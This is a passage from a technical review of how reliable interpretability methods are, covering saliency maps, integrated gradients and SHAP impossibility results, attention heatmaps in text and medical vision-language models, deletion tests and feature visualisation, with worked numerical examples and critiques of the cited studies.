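A baseline of zero can also represent different colours in two networks that do the same job. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) trained a network on handwritten digits in which black was 0 and white was 1. They then made a second network for the same digits with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so black became −1 and white became 0. The second network had the same weights as the first and differed only in the constants in its first layer. Where a unit had computed w·x + b, its new constant was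 b − w·m, with m as the shift. This cancels the shift exactly, so every later activation and output is the same for corresponding images. Both networks were 98.3% accurate.

The plain gradient and guided backpropagation gave identical maps for the two networks, but gradient times input did not. A one-pixel network with the output 2x shows why. The shift changes a white pixel's value from 1 to 0 and a black pixel's from 0 to −1, and the second network computes 2x + 2, so the outputs stay the same. The gradient is 2 in both networks, but multiplying it by the pixel's value gives the white pixel a score of 2 before the shift and 0 after it, while the black pixel's score goes from 0 to −2. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero changed for the same reason, and so did the tested version of LRP, which in effect also uses a baseline of zero.

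Integrated gradients with a black baseline passed this test, because the baseline shifted by the same amount as the image. It failed when Kindermans and colleagues added a chequered pattern to every image instead of a constant brightness. The baseline was still a uniform image, set to the darkest value in the data, and the pattern appeared in the digit's saliency map.

The analyst should probably have added the pattern to the baseline as well, which would have left the difference between image and baseline unchanged, and so the map too. The result therefore seems less damaging to integrated gradients than to gradient times input, which has no stated baseline to adjust. But adjusting the baseline correctly requires the analyst to know every step of the preprocessing. Many image pipelines, for example, subtract the average brightness, so a baseline of zero means mid-grey rather than black.

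Passing this test is weak evidence for a method, because guided backpropagation passed even though its maps barely change when every weight in the network is randomised.

### One score for opposite behaviour

Choosing a sensible baseline does not settle what a score allows a viewer to infer. Take a model with a single input, a baseline of 0 and an actual input of 1, and compare two functions:

f(x) = x and g(x) = 3x − 2x².

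The functions f(x) = x and g(x) = 3x − 2x² are both 0 at the baseline, x = 0, and 1 at the input, x = 1. The gradient of f is 1 everywhere, so integrated gradients gives a score of 1. The gradient of g is 3 − 4x, which falls steadily from 3 to −1 between the baseline and the input. Its average is also 1, so g gets the same score. But if x increases from 1 to 1.1, f rises to 1.1 and g falls to 0.88. Someone who takes the score to mean that more of this input would raise the output would therefore be wrong about g.

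In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this for methods that are complete and linear. Completeness means that the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline, or from an average over a set of reference inputs. Linearity means that if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a popular relative of the Shapley–Shubik method that fills in missing inputs from reference data.

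With one input, completeness alone fixes the score, so every function that agrees with f at 0 and 1 gets a score of 1. The same reasoning extends to many inputs if the model is a sum of functions that each use one input. Linearity lets integrated gradients score each function separately, and completeness fixes each score from that function's values at the two endpoints. Someone could then bend any of these functions near the actual input, keeping its endpoint values the same, without changing any score.

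The theorem covers any moderately rich class of models, roughly one whose models can change slope near the input and compensate elsewhere. This includes neural networks but not linear models. A linear model has the same slope everywhere, so a score of 1 over a distance of 1 does mean a slope of 1.

Bilodeau and colleagues show that, for such classes, the scores from these methods can be no better than random guessing for answering yes-or-no questions about the model's behaviour, such as whether a small increase in an input would raise the output. Any rule based only on the score of 1 must treat f and g the same way. If it answers "yes" with probability p, it is right about f with probability p and about g with probability 1 − p. These probabilities always add up to 1, as they would if the answer came from flipping a biased coin and ignoring the score. The theorem also applies to questions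 about whether a model relies on a spurious feature and what an applicant could change to get a different decision.

The theorem describes the worst case, so it doesn't imply that integrated gradients is right only half the time on the networks people train, which may bend much less than g. But a user who has only the map can't tell which case applies. The theorem also doesn't apply to the plain gradient, which isn't complete. The plain gradient is 1 for f and −1 for g, so it gives the right answer for a small enough change.

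Bilodeau and colleagues also show that, once the question is precise, one can answer it by running the model on many altered inputs and looking at the outputs. For f and g, this takes two evaluations each, at 1 and at 1.1. The user must first decide which changes matter and how large they are, and a map makes it easy to skip that step.

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a reply, and it extends the negative result to more methods. It starts from all the functions a model could be, given its prediction for one input. An explanation rules some of them out, and counts as informative only if the remaining set is less complex, as measured by how well its members could fit random labels. On this definition, even the gradient is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, because knowing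 the slope at one point barely constrains the function elsewhere. SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth.

SHAP values and gradients become informative under extra assumptions, such as shallow trees for SHAP and limits on slope and curvature for the gradient. Suppose the slope at x = 1 is −1, and the developer guarantees that the slope never changes by more than 4 per unit of x, as is true of g. If x increases by h, the output changes by at most −h + 2h², so any increase of less than 0.5 lowers the output. Alternatively, the developer can show that the explanation holds throughout a region around the input. Günther and colleagues conclude that without such additions current explanations of single predictions are "meaningless". That seems too strong for someone who only wants to know the effect of a tiny change, which the gradient gives. It is a fair criticism of using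 one map to audit a model, though they analyse tabular data and leave images to future work.

### Equally accurate models with different maps

People often use a network's saliency map to learn about the task as well as the network, for instance to find out which signs of a disease are visible in a scan. This assumes that another equally accurate network would have a similar map, and there are good reasons to doubt that.

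In *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads give a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable under retraining and complete, where "complete" means only that it ranks every pair. The core of the proof can be seen in a lender's data that include income and the ratio of debt to income, which are strongly correlated. One model may rely mainly on income, and an equally accurate model, trained on the same data from a different random seed, mainly on the ratio. If the lender retrains and the first model is replaced by the second, a faithful ranking has to reverse, so a ranking that stays fixed is wrong about one of the models. In a survey of 77 public datasets, the paper found unstable rankings in 68%. (It mistakenly describes Bilodeau's theorem as showing that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, although integrated gradients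 has both.)

Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the scores over many retrained models, which produces a tie between interchangeable features. The tie is a reasonable answer for someone studying the task, but it is less useful to an applicant whom a particular model has rejected, because that model may have used income and ignored the ratio.

The instability also occurs in neural networks. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 networks that differed only in some random aspect of training, such as the starting weights or the order of the examples. From each pool they kept the networks whose accuracy was close to the best, called a Rashomon set. When two of these networks predicted the same class for the same input, they counted how many top-ranked features their saliency maps shared. They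 made the maps with the plain gradient, integrated gradients, LRP and an occlusion method.

On three tabular datasets, different starting weights generally reduced the overlap more than a different order of examples did. On two sets of small images, the effects of the sources of randomness differed less. Apicella and colleagues suggest that chance agreement may be more common for images, because the top 10% of an image contains hundreds of values and the top 10% of a table only a handful. This is unlikely to explain much, because two random selections of 10% share about 10% of their members on average, whatever the total. The researchers also used different types of network for tables and images, which makes the comparison hard to interpret.

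Apicella and colleagues acknowledge that a low overlap between two networks' maps does not prove that the networks work differently. Gradients of deep networks can look much like noise, and noisy maps would disagree even if the networks relied on the same parts of the input. Anyone who uses maps to choose between equally accurate models therefore needs a way to judge the maps.

Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* that some common measures of explanation quality are unsuitable for judging whether explanations distinguish between models that perform about equally well. Several compare only the order or the signs of an explanation's scores with those of a reference explanation. For two linear models with weights (0.7, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.3), any given explanation scores the same against both on such measures,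 although the first model gives its first input relatively more weight. People can also deceive deliberately by altering a model so that its explanations change while its predictions stay the same.

AXE, a measure of explanation quality, tests whether the features an explanation ranks highest are enough on their own to predict the model's output, using similar cases from the data. It was tested on ten models for credit and criminal justice data. The models relied on race or gender but had been altered to hide it. AXE scored the correct explanation above the false ones every time. Of two measures based on disturbing the inputs, one failed in three of the ten cases and the other in seven.

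However, AXE measures whether a feature predicts the output, which a feature can do even if the model doesn't use it. In these tests, the false features were much worse predictors than the true one. If a model used income and the debt ratio tracked income perfectly, AXE would give the same score to an explanation naming income and one naming the debt ratio. To find out which feature the model used, someone would have to change one while holding the other fixed.

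## Attention heatmaps in text models and medical image models

A model computes attention weights itself and uses them to produce its output, so drawing them does not require choosing a baseline or a replacement for missing pixels, the choices that trouble saliency maps. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) calls visualising these weights the easiest and most popular way to interpret a model's decisions. The usual heatmap colours each word or image patch by its weight, and viewers tend to take the brightest ones as the reasons for the output, although a large weight need not have a large effect on it.

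### From a weight to an effect

An attention layer computes three lists of numbers from the token at each position, called a query, a key and a value. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced transformers, gives the formula

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V,

where the rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of each key. To update position i, the layer multiplies the query at i by the key at every position, number by number, and adds up the products. This gives one score per position. The softmax turns the scores into positive weights αᵢⱼ that add up to 1, and the layer then adds up the values in those proportions: Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ.

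Attention weights depend only on the queries and keys, but a token's contribution to the output is its weight multiplied by its value vector. A token can therefore have a large weight and contribute almost nothing. Suppose one token has a weight of 0.8 and a value vector of length 0.5, and another has a weight of 0.2 and a value vector of length 6. Their contributions have lengths 0.4 and 1.2, so the first token looks four times as important in the heatmap but contributes a third as much.

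Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, found this pattern in BERT. The separator, a token that marks the boundary between two passages in the input, receives very large weights, although earlier researchers had found that changing those weights hardly affected BERT's predictions of missing words. Kobayashi and colleagues measured the transformed value vectors on 992 extracts from Wikipedia. The separator's vectors tended to be short where its weights were large (a rank correlation of −0.69), so its contributions were small. For ordinary tokens the correlation was only −0.06. A likely explanation is that the weights have to add up to 1, so a layer with nothing useful to collect puts the weight on a token with little content.

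Vector length does not establish what affects the output either. The layer adds its result to the numbers already at the position, and later layers may not use what it added. The same information may also reach the output by another route, in which case blocking one route changes nothing. The version of BERT in this study has 12 layers, each with 12 sets of attention weights called heads, so a heatmap of one head shows one of 144 sets.

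### The dispute of 2019

Researchers first argued about whether attention explains a prediction using simpler networks with a single attention layer. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mainly studied recurrent networks that read a text word by word in both directions and produce a vector at each position. The attention layer averages these vectors, and a final step turns the average into a prediction. The tasks included judging film reviews, sorting news, detecting diabetes in hospital records and answering questions.

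Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, the attention weights should roughly agree with other measures of each word's importance. They used Kendall's τ to compare the weights with the gradient and with the change in output after deleting each word. Kendall's τ is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For film reviews, τ was about 0.37 against the gradient, so the rankings agreed on roughly two thirds of pairs. For separating newsgroup posts about hockey from those about baseball, it was about 0.1, little better than chance. The gradient and the deletion scores generally agreed with each other more than either agreed with attention.

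Jain and Wallace also expected different weights to produce different predictions. In one negative review, the network put most of its attention on the word "waste" and gave a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive. They found another set of weights that concentrated on "was" and gave the same 0.01. Shuffling the original weights changed the output by a median of 0.006. For many texts in every dataset, they found very different weights that gave almost the same output. The main exception was hospital records that the network classified as showing diabetes, probably because a few words in those records were decisive.

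The recurrent network helps to explain these results, because the vector it passes to the attention layer at "was" contains information from the whole review. Suppose every position carries a sentiment score between −3.9 and −4.1. Any weighted average is then close to −4, and moving all the attention from "waste" to "was" makes almost no difference. The heatmap colours words, but the weights apply to vectors that mix many words. When Jain and Wallace used a simpler network that processed each word separately, τ for film reviews rose to about 0.65.

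In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) used an easier test of attention. They asked only whether the weights correctly ranked the importance of the vectors entering the attention layer, regardless of which words had gone into those vectors. They set the largest weight to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1 and reran the final step, then did the same with a randomly chosen weight. Removing the largest weight usually had the bigger effect. However, in networks that attended to whole sentences, neither removal changed the predicted class for 84% to 90% of documents, depending on the dataset.

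A document may contain several sentences that each suffice for the classification, so Serrano and Smith also removed vectors one after another until the prediction changed. Removing them in order of the gradient with respect to each attention weight often changed the prediction with fewer removals than using the order of the weights themselves. In ten of the 16 networks that mixed information between words before attention, the gradient order needed fewer removals for more than half of the documents. In networks without this mixing, the attention order did about as well as the gradient order or better, which fits Jain and Wallace's results. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention is a noisy guide to importance.

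Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They accepted the low correlations but objected to the search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had changed the weights for each text separately, without changing the rest of the network. No trained network had produced those weights, and they are easy to find when a film review has about 179 weights on average, all feeding into a single number. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that another explanation does not make the original one false.

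Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the tasks needed attention by training networks that had to weight every position equally. On business and world news, the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. Attention weights that a network does not need are a poor test case, so they dropped the news tasks. For diabetes, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

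Next they trained complete networks to imitate the original predictions while attending as differently as possible. These networks made nearly the same predictions with clearly different attention, though the weights changed less than in Jain and Wallace's search. On film reviews, one such network scored 0.906 and the original scored 0.902. The average distance between their attention weights was 0.405, out of a maximum of 0.69.

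Wiegreffe and Pinter's best evidence in favour of attention came from giving a recurrent network's attention weights to a simpler model that processed each word without its neighbours. On film reviews, this model scored 0.863 with equal weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself and 0.905 with the recurrent network's weights. With weights from a network trained to attend differently, it scored only 0.700. Three of the four tasks showed the same pattern. The original weights therefore highlight words that are informative about the label. But the network's output may not depend on those words, so this test is better evidence about the task than about how the network reached a particular prediction.

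Later experiments suggest that alternative weights are easier to find for some tasks and kinds of training than for others. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to extend Wiegreffe and Pinter's method to question answering and to judging whether one sentence follows from another, but could not produce clearly different weights. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) trained classifiers to predict masked words as well, and found that moving the attention then changed more predictions on nearly every dataset. The two sides also wanted different things from an explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter defend attention as a plausible explanation, but concede that their results should worry anyone looking for a single faithful one. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why anyone seeking a faithful explanation would prefer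 attention to saliency methods, which are designed to score the input. Saliency methods have serious faults too, but most take account of everything between the input and the output.

### Following attention through several layers

In a transformer, the mixing happens again in every layer. Abnar and Zuidema proposed attention rollout to estimate how much of each original token reaches a later position. Let W be the matrix of attention weights in one layer, averaged over its heads. Since each position also keeps its old numbers, rollout gives equal shares to attention and to the position itself:

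A = 0.5W + 0.5I,

where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying these matrices across the layers gives the rollout, R = A_L … A₂A₁. The entry Rᵢⱼ is the estimated share of input token j in position i after the last layer.

Suppose a two-layer model reads two words. In the first layer, position 1 takes 20% from itself and 80% from position 2, while position 2 takes 60% from position 1 and 40% from itself. Averaging these weights with the identity matrix gives A₁ the rows (0.6, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.7). In the second layer, position 1 attends only to position 2, so a heatmap of that layer colours only the second word. Rollout gives 0.5 × (0.6, 0.4) + 0.5 × (0.3, 0.7) = (0.45, 0.55). The first word gets almost half the credit because, after the first layer, both positions contain information from it.

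Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer that predicted whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They blanked out one word at a time and compared the effects with the final layer's attention. The average rank correlation was 0.29 for the raw weights and 0.71 for rollout. When they used gradients as the measure of importance instead, the correlation rose only from 0.46 to 0.54. For a small version of BERT that judged film reviews, the correlations with the gradient were very low, at 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout.

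Rollout uses only the attention weights, so a separator token with a large weight and a short value vector would still receive a high score. It also leaves out what the MLP layers do. Abnar and Zuidema acknowledge these simplifications and warn that in models that generate text, where each position attends only to earlier ones, rollout favours the start of the text unless corrected. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) uses "influence" and "information flow" only for the quantities that rollout computes, not for what happens to the model's activations.

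### Three tests on chest X-rays

Vision-language models answer questions about images. They process patches of the image together with the tokens of the question, so researchers can draw the attention from text to patches as a heatmap over the image. If a model answers that a chest X-ray shows an enlarged heart and the heatmap is bright over the heart, a doctor may well feel reassured. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested whether such heatmaps justify that reassurance. They mainly tested MedGemma-4B, a medical model that divides an image into 16 × 16 patches, both as released and after several rounds of fine-tuning.

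The researchers used 637 X-rays from the public PadChest collection, on which radiologists had drawn boxes around the findings. They kept the brightest tenth of each heatmap and measured how much of it covered the box. For the base MedGemma model, the average coverage was 0.037, compared with 0.042 for boxes that had been shifted, 0.052 for boxes placed far away and 0.048 for boxes of random size. The model's attention was not concentrated on the findings, but there is little reason to think that it avoids them, because the 95% confidence interval for the true box (0.031 to 0.044) includes the score for the shifted box.

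Boxes include a lot of healthy tissue, so Sadanandan and Behzadan also used 643 cases from another collection, CheXlocalize, in which radiologists had outlined the findings pixel by pixel. No heatmap from a vision-language model had more than 22% of its total inside the outline. As controls, they used Grad-CAM heatmaps from two older classifiers trained on chest X-rays, DenseNet121 and ResNet50. Both classifiers' heatmaps did significantly better than shuffled ones, and the researchers conclude that the problem is with the vision-language heatmaps, not the measure.

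The scores for DenseNet121 support this only in part. It had 20.9% of its heatmap inside the outline, against 21.4% for the best vision-language heatmap. Its brightest point fell inside the outline in 37.5% of cases, 12.5 percentage points more than for shuffled heatmaps. A method that multiplies MedGemma's attention by gradients reached 39.7% for one version of the model, a gain of 17.1 points. DenseNet121 scored higher on how precisely the heatmap picked out the right pixels (0.306 against 0.279), but its gain over shuffling was again smaller. Sadanandan and Behzadan write that the classifiers had the larger gains, which these figures contradict. The controls show that the test can detect a heatmap that fits the outlines better than chance, but not that the classifiers' heatmaps fit much better than the best ones from MedGemma.

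Overlap with a radiologist's drawing measures plausibility, whereas the third test measures faithfulness directly. Sadanandan and Behzadan covered each of the 256 patches in turn with uniform grey and recorded how far the model's preference for its answer fell. They compared the resulting map of which patches mattered with the attention heatmap on 474 X-rays. The average rank correlation was −0.098 for base MedGemma and ranged from −0.050 to −0.168 for the fine-tuned versions. Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose model, had a correlation of −0.117 on a coarser grid.

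These correlations are reliably below zero but very small, so a patch's brightness is almost no help in predicting whether hiding it would matter. When Sadanandan and Behzadan ignored the direction of the change, counting a patch as important whether hiding it weakened or strengthened the answer, the correlation for base MedGemma became −0.263. Integrated gradients did no better on this measure, at −0.276. Hiding single patches can also miss important regions, because a finding that extends over several patches may remain visible when only one is covered. Even so, the map made by hiding patches had 14.8% of its total inside the radiologists' boxes, compared with 8.7% for attention. Base MedGemma thus seems to have made some use of the right regions, though its attention heatmap showed little of this.

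LLaVA-RAD, a model built for radiology, gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, so hiding patches of the image could hardly change its answers. Its heatmap still had a positive rank correlation of 0.137 with the effects of hiding patches. Rank correlation ignores size, so effects of 0.001 and 0.002 rank in the same order as effects of 1 and 2, and here the heatmap slightly matched the order of very small effects. A doctor who read it as showing the evidence for the answer would be wrong, because the answer came almost entirely from the question.

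On a second collection of X-rays, VinDr-CXR, the correlations for three versions of MedGemma were slightly positive (0.061, 0.061 and 0.053). Attention and importance were therefore almost unrelated in both collections, but not consistently opposed. Sadanandan and Behzadan do not report this correlation for the two classifiers, so their study does not show whether Grad-CAM would have passed the same test.

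They also tested CheXagent, a specialist chest X-ray model that provides no attention heatmap. They hid the radiologist's whole box and compared the effect with that of hiding a random region of the same size. On PadChest the difference was small enough to be due to chance, but on VinDr-CXR hiding the box had a much larger effect. So a model's answer can depend on the right part of an X-ray, and hiding that part can show this without a heatmap.

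### What to put in place of a hidden patch

The results of such tests depend on what replaces the hidden parts, as Picard and colleagues found for ResNet-50. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026), a breast MRI study, shows how large the effect can be. It used the deletion test and its counterpart, insertion. Deletion removes more and more patches, starting with the most important, and the score is the area under the curve of the model's confidence. A lower score is better, because removing the patches that matter should make the confidence fall quickly. Insertion starts from an empty image and restores the patches in the same order, so a higher score is better.

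Poolpol and colleagues trained a vision transformer to classify MRI scans of single breasts as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They then ran the deletion test on 116 scans with four ways of removing a patch: making it black, making it white, giving it the lowest brightness in that scan, or blocking the transformer from attending to it. The table compares a random order of patches with three methods that use gradients.

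| Order of removal | Black | Lowest brightness | White | Attention blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |

Grad-CAM beat the random order by only 0.008 with black patches, and the confidence intervals overlapped. When Poolpol and colleagues blocked attention instead, the gap was 0.176. HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, did slightly worse than random in one test and clearly better in the other. The maps were the same in both tests, so someone who tried only black patches could have concluded that Grad-CAM was useless for this model.

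The black used here was far darker than anything in the scans. A few such patches probably disrupt the model so badly that their location hardly matters. The random score of 0.355 is close to the one third expected from guessing among three classes. Blocking attention removes a patch without adding a strange new one, and Poolpol and colleagues consider it the most principled of the four methods. But it works only on transformers, and the model may still not handle a scan with many missing patches normally.

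The comparison between methods also depends on whether a map is specific to one class. An attention heatmap is the same for every class, unlike a Grad-CAM map. With attention blocked, the last layer's attention scored 0.407 for deletion, worse than Grad-CAM's 0.336. Poolpol and colleagues averaged the Grad-CAM maps over all three classes, using absolute gradients, which worsened the score to 0.475. Much of Grad-CAM's advantage seems to come from being specific to one class. The attention heatmap was still much better than the random order, which scored 0.512, so attention can help show which patches matter, at least in this classifier. The classifier was right only 57% of the time, and the methods might rank differently for a better one.

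These results make it reasonable to question the choice of grey in the chest X-ray study, although Sadanandan and Behzadan did try other fills, and none produced a positive correlation on PadChest. Their insertion test is less convincing. Restoring patches in the order given by the heatmap of DenseNet121, the control, scored 0.690, against 0.666 for a random order. The gain of 0.024 was statistically significant, but if even the control gains so little, the test can hardly distinguish good heatmaps from bad ones.

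### Sharp attention and correct answers

People also take an attention heatmap concentrated on the relevant object as a sign that the model's answer is likely to be right. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL, three open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. It found almost no correlation between whether an answer was correct and either how spread out the attention was or how many separate areas it fell into (−0.012 and 0.001 over 3,090 questions). In one case, PaliGemma wrongly answered no when asked whether a dog was wearing a collar, although its attention formed a single concentrated area.

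Attention still mattered to the computation. Hiding the 30% of patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points for LLaVA-1.5 and 11.3 for PaliGemma. These drops are measured against accuracy on the full image, so they don't show that hiding a different 30% would have lowered accuracy less. The attention weights also contained some information about whether an answer was correct, but a viewer could not see it. A classifier trained on attention from all 32 layers of LLaVA-1.5 ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one about 73% of the time, where chance is 50%. A simple classifier trained on the activations of a single layer reached about 96% on questions about whether an object was present.

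*Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports the same near-zero correlations, but it is not independent confirmation because it comes from largely the same team and uses the same 3,090 questions. The correlations also do not measure faithfulness. A heatmap could faithfully show which patches led a model to a wrong answer, and perhaps be sharply focused too. For these models, the correlations rule out using a sharp heatmap as a reason to trust the answer.

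### A map made from yes-or-no questions

*AnswerMap* (2026) proposes building the heatmap from the model's outputs instead of its attention. The method cuts an image into strips, for example eight horizontal and eight vertical, then shows the model each strip alone and asks whether it contains the object. If pᵢ is the probability of "yes" for row i and qⱼ the probability for column j, the cell where they cross scores pᵢqⱼ. An 8 × 8 map takes 16 runs of the model, whereas hiding one cell at a time takes 65, including one on the full image. Since the method needs only output probabilities, it also works on closed models such as GPT-6 Sol.

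The researchers tested the maps on Qwen3-VL-4B, an open model. They asked it to point at an object and checked whether the map scored that location above a randomly chosen one. The map did so 82% of the time, compared with 38% for attention at its best layer. They attribute attention's poor result to tokens that receive large weights whatever the question, much like the separator in BERT. In a second test, on questions about text in photographs, they greyed out the eight highest-scoring cells of 64. This changed 53.4% of the answers that had been correct, compared with 18.8% for the cells with the most attention and 8.2% for random cells. Choosing cells by hiding them one at a time changed 48.8%, and with a larger model the two methods were almost level (45.8% and 45.0%). The main advantage of the maps over hiding cells is therefore that they need less computation.

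The multiplication can also highlight cells that contain no object. If one truck is in row 2, column 3 and another is in row 6, column 7, the empty cells at row 2, column 7 and row 6, column 3 light up as well. A more basic limitation is that the model answers 16 new questions about strips, and its answers need not reflect how it handled the original question. *AnswerMap* presents reliance on the image as guaranteed, because identical questions about different strips can only get different answers if the strips differ, but this guarantee applies only to the map. A model like LLaVA-RAD could give sensible answers about the strips and still have answered the original question without using the image. Detecting this would require changing the image and asking the original question again.

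## Images synthesised to activate a unit

Saliency maps and attention heatmaps show how a network handled one input. To learn what a unit responds to in general, researchers often use feature visualisation, synthesising an image that activates the unit as strongly as possible. The image may show fur, wheels or a pattern of curves, and a viewer will naturally conclude that the unit detects that thing in photographs.

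### Climbing the gradient of one activation

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced the method under the name activation maximisation. Activation maximisation keeps the trained weights fixed and adjusts the pixels instead. It starts from random pixels, computes the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to every pixel, moves each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats this until the activation hardly increases. The goal is to find

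x* = argmax s(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ,

where s(x) is the activation and ‖x‖ is the length of the image, treated as one long list of numbers. Without this limit, the search could often raise the activation for ever by making the pixel values more extreme. After every step, Erhan and colleagues rescaled the image to the average length of the training images.

A first-layer unit computes a weighted sum of the pixels, so the image of a fixed norm that activates it most is proportional to its weights. For deeper units, Erhan and colleagues hoped that the image would be a "good first-order representation" of what the unit does. They tried the method on small networks for handwritten digits and for 12 × 12 patches of natural images. They ran the search from nine random starts for each unit, and most runs ended at roughly the same pattern. This surprised them, because the activation of a deep unit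 could have many peaks. They also found that each unit's pattern mostly activated that unit rather than the others. Both results suggest that the pattern is characteristic of the unit, but neither measures how the unit responds to ordinary images.

### What the constraints add to the picture

The basic method works badly on larger networks. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, worked with GoogLeNet, a 2014 image classifier also known as Inception-V1. Without further constraints, they got images full of noise and meaningless fine patterns, to which the network nonetheless responded strongly. They think that part of the cause is layers that skip or pool neighbouring positions, because these leave a chequered pattern in the gradient. Most later methods therefore maximise

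s(x) − λR(x).

The regularisation term R(x) is large for images that look unnatural by some chosen measure, and λ sets how much this counts against them.

A unit that detects an edge between two neighbouring pixels shows how the penalty term shapes the picture. Suppose its activation is x1 − x2, with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Starting from mid-grey, (0.5, 0.5), the search without a penalty lightens the first pixel and darkens the second until it reaches (1, 0), the sharpest possible edge. A common kind of penalty discourages differences between neighbours, for example R = (x1 − x2)². With λ = 1 and d = x1 − x2, the search maximises d − d², which is largest at d = 0.5, so it ends at (0.75, 0.25). With λ = 5 it ends at (0.55, 0.45), which looks almost uniformly grey. The unit is the same in all three cases, but a viewer who saw only the last picture could easily think that it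 responded to soft shading. With λ = 1, the overall brightness also depends on the starting point, and a search that starts from (0.4, 0.4) ends at (0.65, 0.15).

*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect in terms of probability. The image that maximises s(x) − λR(x) is also the most probable one under a distribution proportional to exp(s(x)) × exp(−λR(x)). The second factor acts as a prior, an assumption about which images are likely before taking the unit into account. The picture therefore reflects both the unit and the regularisation term, and a viewer can't separate their effects by looking.

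Zhou and colleagues add that the most probable image can look very different from a typical one. For example, if 10,000 pixels vary independently around mid-grey according to a bell curve, the most probable image is plain grey, but almost every image drawn at random is speckled.

Olah and colleagues arrange the constraints from weak to strong. Penalties on fine detail are fairly weak, and suppress real edges along with the noise. Another weak constraint is to shift, rotate and rescale the image at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up. For most of their pictures, Olah and colleagues ran 2,560 steps with shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to 5 degrees and rescaling of up to 5%. A much stronger constraint is to search only among images that a second network, trained on photographs, can generate. This gives the most realistic pictures, but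 it may be unclear which parts come from the network under study and which from the generator. A generator trained mostly on photographs of dogs on lawns might add a lawn to the picture of a unit that responds only to dogs.

Olah and colleagues preferred synthesising images to searching through photographs because synthesis can separate what activates a unit from what merely tends to appear alongside it. They also warned that one image may show only one of the things a unit responds to. For one unit, the basic method produced what looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. When they generated several images together and favoured differences between them, some had no eyes, which suggested that the unit responded mainly to fur texture. Photographs that activated the unit broadly confirmed this, and included one of a spoon with a similar colour and texture. Another unit responded to cats,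 foxes and cars, so Olah and colleagues doubted that single units were always the right thing to visualise. They wrote that feature visualisation by itself "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding" and needs to be combined with other tools.

### Synthetic images and photographs of the same class

Running the network on a synthetic image is enough to check that the image activates its unit, but checking that the same pattern activates the unit in photographs is harder. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Don't trust your eyes*, using last-layer units of an unmodified Inception-V1 because each stands for a known class. They reasoned that if a synthetic image for "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate many of the same earlier units as photographs of cats, such as any units that respond to paws.

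Geirhos and colleagues chose ten classes at random and made ten synthetic images for each. At every layer, they computed the rank correlation between the activations caused by a synthetic image and those caused by a photograph of the same class. They did the same for pairs of photographs from the same class and from different classes, and used these two averages to set the scale:

(r_synthetic − r_different) / (r_same − r_different).

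A score of 1 means that the synthetic image resembles photographs of its class as much as they resemble each other, and a score of 0 means that it resembles them no more than photographs of another class do. For example, if the correlation is 0.30 within a class, 0.20 between classes, and 0.21 between the synthetic images and photographs of their class, the score is 0.1.

The scores stayed near 0 through about the first two thirds of the layers and rose in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images.

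The measurement does not fully support this conclusion, because a synthetic image can activate the unit through a different pattern of earlier activations than a photograph does and still be informative. Suppose a "cat" unit sums the activations of three earlier units, which respond to fur, to ears and to a fine pattern that never occurs in photographs. A photograph of a cat activates the fur and ear units at 1 each, for a total of 2. One synthetic image activates only the fur unit, at 10, and another activates only the fine-pattern unit, also at 10. The first image exaggerates the fur and omits the ears, but it correctly shows that fur matters. The second correctly shows that the cat unit gives weight to the fine pattern, which doesn't help explain how the unit responds to photographs.

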